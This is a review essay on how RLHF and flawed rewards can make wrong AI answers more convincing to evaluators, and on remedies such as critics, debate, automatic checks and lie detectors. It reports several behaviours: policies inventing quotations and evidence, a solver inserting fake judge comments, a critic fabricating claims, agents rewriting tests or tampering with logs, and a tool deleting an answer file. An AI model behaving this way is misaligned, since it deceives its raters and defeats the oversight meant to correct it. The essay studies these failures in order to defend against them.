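| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings, so the extra approval did not reflect better work. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

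Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions per task, in a way that left about 100 for calculating each false positive rate. That is enough to make rises of 18 to 24 points unlikely to be chance, though their exact size is uncertain. The error rate went up for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people did not cause the rises. Evaluators also tried at least as hard when judging the trained policy. They used the full three minutes on both policies' answers to the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

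As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward, using the right answers and the complete tests. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. In the reading task, evaluators more often said they were unsure, because training had rewarded the right choice without improving the arguments. This is good evidence that the flaws in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made wrong answers more convincing.

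### What made the wrong answers convincing

Before reinforcement learning, the policy's arguments for wrong answers to reading questions often had obvious flaws. They might switch from defending answer A to defending answer B, or cite evidence unrelated to the question. After training, the arguments defended one answer throughout, and their logical errors were harder to spot. The policy made up evidence both before and after training, but what it made up afterwards was more believable. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with an invented quotation that mentioned a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator accepted the answer, citing the "statement and statistics". At other times the policy took real fragments of the passage out of context, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

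Evaluators often began checking a program by looking for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained policy made fewer of these. Its wrong programs were also harder to follow, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In several cases a wrong program passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read and failed the evaluator's tests.

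### What the training code left out

Chandna and colleagues, who had planned to build on this work, reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and without human evaluators. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues published chose B for 88.5% of questions.

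A policy that can't work out the answer has little reason to do anything else. The training code cut each story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, but this limit was far lower. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions had become unanswerable. These are a model's estimates, but GPT-4o was a fairly reliable judge, since it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

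The reward models had even less information, with only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, and none of the story. They could not check an argument against the text, so they could reward only how plausible it sounded. This is like training with raters who never know or look up the answer, whereas real raters catch at least some errors.

The control run suggests that both faults mattered. If the code also cut the stories when the policy trained on the true reward, then short stories did not make wrong answers much more convincing unless the reward also favoured convincing arguments whether or not they were true.

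The original paper does not discuss either fault. An appendix lists the inputs for each stage of training, but it omits the story even for the policy, which did see the beginning of it. Readers therefore could not have told from the appendix what the reward model was missing.

### What changed after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could take in longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy chose first and then argued for its choice. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, although an appendix gives 36% to 70%. In the original experiment, it went from about 52% to about 50%.

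They had changed several things at once, so they ran one more test. It kept the new model and instructions but went back to using the shortened stories and hiding the story from the reward model.

| Model and instructions | Access to the story | Accuracy as the training reward rose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Fell slightly |
| New | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Stayed near chance |
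| New | Full for both | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| Original | Full for both | Not tested |

The new model learned the task when the story was restored and only guessed without it. This strongly suggests that the original experiment gave its policy little chance to become more accurate, so the policy's failure to improve is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

The evidence on reward hacking is less clear. Accuracy no longer fell even when the story was still missing, so the new model or the new instructions must have prevented the fall. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless write that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text, which their test contradicts. They also count a result as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, but many researchers would also use the term when the training reward rises while accuracy stays near chance.

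The bigger gap is that nobody showed the repaired policy's answers to people, so the repaired experiment can't establish whether its mistakes became more convincing. That could happen even if accuracy improved. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 72% while the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept, rises from 45% to 70%. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted would fall slightly, from 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% to 0.28 × 0.7 = 19.6%. Users would be a little better off overall, but they would catch only 30% of the remaining mistakes, down from 55%.

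Chandna and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested one of the three settings, and each run took eight processors about three days on a small academic budget. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They object that we can learn little from this experiment about how strongly the incentive acts in ordinary training on paid raters' judgements.

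### The original authors' reply

The LessWrong version of the critique, posted in December 2025, includes a reply from the original authors. They describe their experiment as a model organism, meaning a model built to display a failure so that researchers can study it. They write that they deliberately put flaws in the reward but did not ask for deception in any prompt, training example or reward. They also argue that the set-up was realistic, because popular training software often truncates text and many companies have less computing power than the leading laboratories. They say they left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input because hurried human raters can't check long texts either.

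They have a point about intent, since an exploitable reward is not an instruction to deceive. If it were, almost every reward model would count as one. But the paper said it studied sophistry that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and few readers would take that to describe a reward with deliberate flaws.

The argument about hurried raters is only partly convincing. Real raters do approve claims they have no time to check, but even in three minutes a person can search a passage for a quotation, as the experiment's own evaluators could. The reward model could not check anything. The judges in the study that supplied the task-specific labels also had help, including a tool that verified quotations. The argument also does not explain why the policy was given so little of the story. Truncation may be common, but a developer who wants a model to answer questions about stories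 is unlikely to accept a setting that makes seven in eight of those questions unanswerable.

The reading results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. If the reward does not distinguish true answers from false ones and the policy usually can't find a true one, training can produce arguments that lead real people to accept more falsehoods. The experiment does not show how often ordinary RLHF comes close to these conditions.

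### The programming result

The critique casts less doubt on the programming experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. But they did not retrain a policy on this task, and they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. No replication has failed to reproduce the rise in the false positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9%, but nobody appears to have attempted a full one.

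The result has other limitations. The training reward was a rule that simulated human feedback, so this was not RLHF in the usual sense. The rule gave full marks for passing two easy tests, and evaluators also relied mostly on easy tests, so programs that passed the rule's tests often passed the evaluators' too, as one would expect. This is still a realistic danger wherever raters check code this way. There were also only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

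Part of the rise may also be harmless. A program that crashes immediately and one that fails only on very large inputs both count as wrong, but the second is closer to being right and harder to catch. Training on easy tests could turn the first kind into the second without raising the share of fully correct programs. In one published pair of wrong programs, the share of official tests passed rose from 34.2% to 44.7% after training, but in the pair described earlier it fell by more than half. The average over all the wrong programs would show which pattern is typical.

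### Later experiments on trained persuasion

No later study appears to have fixed the training and repeated the human evaluation. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to persuade people.

The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three studies, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to change their minds. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. They then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (best-of-n sampling). For two open models from Meta, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

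The researchers intended the models to be persuasive but not less accurate, and the false claims seem to have been a by-product. Conversations persuaded people more when they contained more factual claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. So optimising for a human reaction can make a model less truthful even if falsehoods do not earn more reward. However, the reaction in this experiment was a change of opinion, whereas raters who judge correctness would penalise the false claims they recognise.

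Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger difference between two versions of GPT-4o. The version from March 2025 shifted opinions by 3.50 points more than the one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI trained the two versions differently but did not publish the details, so we can't tell from this comparison whether human feedback was responsible.

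Preference training does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 that they had already trained on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade. Further training on examples of persuasive arguments increased the average change of opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. A final stage of preference training, on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, increased it only to 0.185.

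That last difference is far from significant, but Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this does not prove the final stage had no effect. With about 175 people in each group, the data are compatible with a benefit of up to about 0.24 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.30 from the previous stage. Both stages also drew on the same collection of arguments, so the preference pairs may have added little new information. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that selection by a reward model increased persuasion and training on examples did not. They had collected many thousands of new conversations for their reward model, which may explain the difference.

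*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines how feedback training changes a model's language. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test involving product recommendations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). This shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but counting misleading phrases doesn't measure how many people believe them.

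Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied fabricated citations, which readers can catch only by looking up the source. Across twelve versions of open models, the rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before the models were further trained as assistants and 56.7% afterwards. A simple preference model that saw only surface features of the citations ranked the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. No people judged the answers, and Naboulsi concedes that the models may simply have learned to supply citations when asked. A preregistered prediction, that fabrication would increase most where it was most tempting, failed.

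Some human studies test finished models without comparing them before and after training. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at persuading quiz-takers of both right and wrong answers than people with a financial incentive to persuade them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more of a model's answers when they also saw its reasoning or a later explanation. They accepted especially many wrong answers when the explanation argued only in the answer's favour. These results make it plausible that better arguments could raise false positive rates, as in the reading task, but they do not show that feedback training produces such arguments.

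## Ways to make evaluators harder to fool

If training can make wrong answers more convincing, evaluators need to be harder to fool. Developers can show raters more, as with the white lines in the claw task, help them judge what they see, or replace their opinions with an automatic check. These repairs act earlier than KL penalties and ensembles, which only limit how far a policy can exploit a reward model, and earlier than modelling raters' beliefs, which reinterprets labels that raters have already given.

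### Sources and better-prepared raters

When an answer comes with sources, a rater can check a quotation instead of searching for evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early language models that supported their answers this way. Sources make a policy more likely to be penalized for inventing facts, but a source can be wrong, and even a correct one can mislead, as with the publication date of *1984*.

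*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such evidence helps. People recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. With web search available, they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of five or six raters per sentence raised this to 80.6%. Five raters who were each 75% accurate and made independent mistakes would have reached about 90%, so the raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences.

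An AI rater that searched the web was more accurate, at 87.7%. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

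New groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Seeing only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did better than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got right but worse on those it had got wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

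With quotations and majority votes, the combination of people and AI reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of this improvement may be due to practice. When raters from the same pool later worked without help, the combination still reached 90.3%, and individual raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence lowered their accuracy. Practice may therefore improve accuracy as much as assistance does, at least on a task as uniform as checking single sentences.

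*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found less room for people to improve on a model's answers in tests of knowledge, reading, fact-finding and deception detection. The human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9% of questions, and GPT-5-mini's answer was right on 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers showed raters its two likeliest answers with explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because raters adopted correct suggestions. Raters did not improve significantly when the model's answer was wrong.

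This matters for training because a rater who mostly adopts an AI's suggestions also passes on its systematic errors. Xu and colleagues tried another method, in which the model split each question into smaller ones and raters answered those the model was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on reading questions but did not raise it on deception. The smaller questions probably concerned the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

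Paying for accuracy may not make raters more critical. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its mistakes, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

Giving a model credit for saying "I don't know" changes the reward without making raters better at spotting errors, so it does nothing about false answers that raters believe.

### AI critics

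Raters can miss a bug even when they can see the whole program. An AI critic is a model that points out possible flaws before the rater judges the answer. This should help because checking whether a given line contains a mistake is usually easier than finding the mistake in the whole program.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic from OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. Unlike ordinary raters, they therefore knew where the bug was when they ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

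Contractors who reviewed code without help caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than the AI critic did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critic also reported more trivial or non-existent problems than people did. Contractors who edited its drafts wrote critiques about as complete as the critic's own, with fewer invented bugs.

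OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did this 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much the critique helped, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have lowered a rating because they believed a critique describing a flaw that did not exist.

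A critic improves the labels only if it exposes more false answers than it discredits true ones. Suppose raters approve a right answer at rate a and a wrong one at rate f. The critic talks them out of approving a right answer with probability h, and out of approving a wrong one with probability c. The two approval rates become

a · (1 − h) and f · (1 − c)

and the gap between them widens only if f · c is greater than a · h. With invented rates of a = 0.9 and f = 0.5, the gap starts at 0.4. A careful critic with c = 0.5 and h = 0.1 widens it to 0.56. A more forceful one with c = 0.8 and h = 0.6 exposes more wrong answers but narrows the gap to 0.26, because it also turns raters against most of the right ones.

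Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer critics with AI models as judges. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its solution. A critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic reduced the judge's false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as it did without the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

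In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairings are too few for a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same researchers with an added mathematics test, describes the condition for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

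### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a training method that rewards whichever model convinces the judge.

The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than truths. A false answer conflicts with some fact, and an opponent who knows that fact can point out the conflict. The liar then has to explain the conflict away with another false claim, which the opponent can also attack. Eventually the argument should reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. If honest debaters usually win, training a model to win debates also trains it to be honest.

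But debaters win by persuading the judge, who may consistently favour confident or lengthy arguments. A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in an argument so complicated that neither the opponent nor the judge can find it. Researchers have designed a version called prover-estimator debate to reduce this second risk. Guan and Hou trained language models on it in *When Debate Fails* and found that the assumptions behind its theoretical guarantees did not hold in practice.

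#### Judges who could not see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. AI debaters argued over two answers to a question about a science-fiction story, which they could read and the judges could not. After three rounds, the judges chose an answer. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

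| What the judge had | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also used best-of-N sampling to make the models more persuasive. AI judges then became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. This result supports the claim that truth has an advantage when someone is there to challenge a lie. It also shows the risk of optimising one-sided explanations for approval, as ordinary RLHF does.

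However, the task was unusually favourable to debate, because the judges lacked the text and the debaters supplied verified pieces of it. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had helped less in earlier experiments where judges could see all the relevant information. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts, the raters did no better than without help.

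In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people without hiding a text from them. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and with only about a hundred people per group, the final difference of nine points could be due to chance.

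Combining the votes of several people who had read the same debate, and giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate in a group brought no improvement. More confident participants were more accurate. Accuracy was 61.3% among all participants who judged a debate on the topic they were asked about, but 75% among the most confident 28%. Developers could therefore discard uncertain labels, but they would need to collect several times as many.

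AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In another test, AI judges discussed the debate with each other after researchers had told some of them to hold a false belief. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Carro and colleagues suggest that the same-model result may challenge the idea that truth is easier to defend. The evidence is indirect because it comes from judges deferring to a majority, not debaters trying to expose a lie.

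Better models will not necessarily make debate more reliable. Engels and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Elasky and colleagues, compared four tests of oversight as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grew. Debate had the highest success rate for the same gap, but the rate fell in all four tests as the overseen system became stronger.

#### Training on debates

The experiments so far mostly measure judges' verdicts on finished arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also trained the debaters, which made judges more accurate. It is still unknown whether a policy trained against a judge for a long time will learn to fool it.

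Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters. One copy of a model solved a mathematics problem, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judge then gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Both copies learned from these rewards while the judge stayed the same. The known answers weren't used in training, so the researchers could use them to see when the judge was being fooled.

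Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers.

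The stability matters more than the two-point gain, since developers who lack known answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent only half their training on solutions, which could have delayed the point at which the solver learned to exploit the judge. But when the researchers weakened the judge, training was more stable if the solver could rebut the critique than if there was only a critique, which suggests that the debate's content also helped.

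The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also found that reward hacking developed faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions, the usual format in RLHF, than when it judged one solution at a time.

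### Automatic checks

When a program can check a mathematical answer or test the policy's code, developers can base the label on the result instead of a rater's opinion. The policy then gets no reward for a confident tone or flattery.

In the DeepMind experiment, when the reward came from known answers, the policy improved much more on its training problems than on new ones. When the reward came from the AI judge, it rose by similar amounts on both. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while each mathematical problem needs particular skills. A policy can therefore learn a trick on a few questions and use it everywhere, so even a small number of badly judged answers is dangerous.

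A check removes human error only from what it covers. Suppose a program gives the wrong output on 1% of possible inputs. The chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

0.99ⁿ

which is 71% for 34 tests and still 5% for 300. Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever passes, including programs that work only on the kinds of input that the tests contain. Developers can respond with more and harder tests. CodeContests+, the collection of programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used, adds generated tests to an older collection, which reduced the number of wrong programs that passed.

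Adding tests does not help if the policy can change them. Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and tampering with logs among the ways AI agents exploit test-based rewards. Similarly, the program-repair tool on Krakovna's list deleted the file containing the right answers. Keeping the tests where the policy can't access them prevents the most direct form of this tampering.

Fact-checking rewards, like the sentence-by-sentence one that Ma and colleagues built, are meant to extend automatic checks to ordinary questions. Unlike running a program, this kind of check relies on a model's judgment, which can be wrong. The fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study, for example, misjudged about one sentence in eight.

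Training a fact-checker can also reward a shortcut. In the data that Ma and colleagues collected, about 87% of answers were correct, so a checker that approved everything would look accurate. Their checker became worse at finding false sentences when they trained it with reinforcement learning and rewarded only correct verdicts. It improved after they added an extra reward for catching errors and a penalty for missing them. Even with a perfect checker, a policy could avoid false statements by saying very little, so it makes sense to reward usefulness separately, as Ma and colleagues did.

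No such check exists for many of the tasks people most want help with. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of long documents, open-ended research and decisions that involve conflicting values. A program can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the original, but someone still has to judge whether the summary left out the most important point. When labels depend on such judgements, a lie detector can select answers for more careful review. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that with this method, larger models ended up with less undetected deception than smaller ones.

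### The repairs compared

The effects in this table come from different tasks and evaluators, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Repair | Link it mends | Best measured effect | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources shown to raters | What the rater sees | Accuracy on difficult sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3% | Sources can mislead, and practised raters gained nothing |
| Several independent raters | The label | Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6% | Raters share mistakes |
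| AI critic | From what the rater sees to the label | AI judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often | Critics invent flaws |
| Debate before a judge | From what the judge sees to the label | Human accuracy was 88%, compared with 60% without help | Much of the gain may depend on evidence the judge lacks |
| Training on debates | From the label to the policy's behaviour | Closed 45% of the gap to training on known answers | The critic can learn to fool the judge |
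| Automatic checks | Replace the rater's label | Peak accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 72.6% with an AI judge | Incomplete tests, and no check for open-ended tasks |
| Lie detectors | Which labels get careful review | Less undetected deception in larger models | Careful reviewers can still be mistaken |
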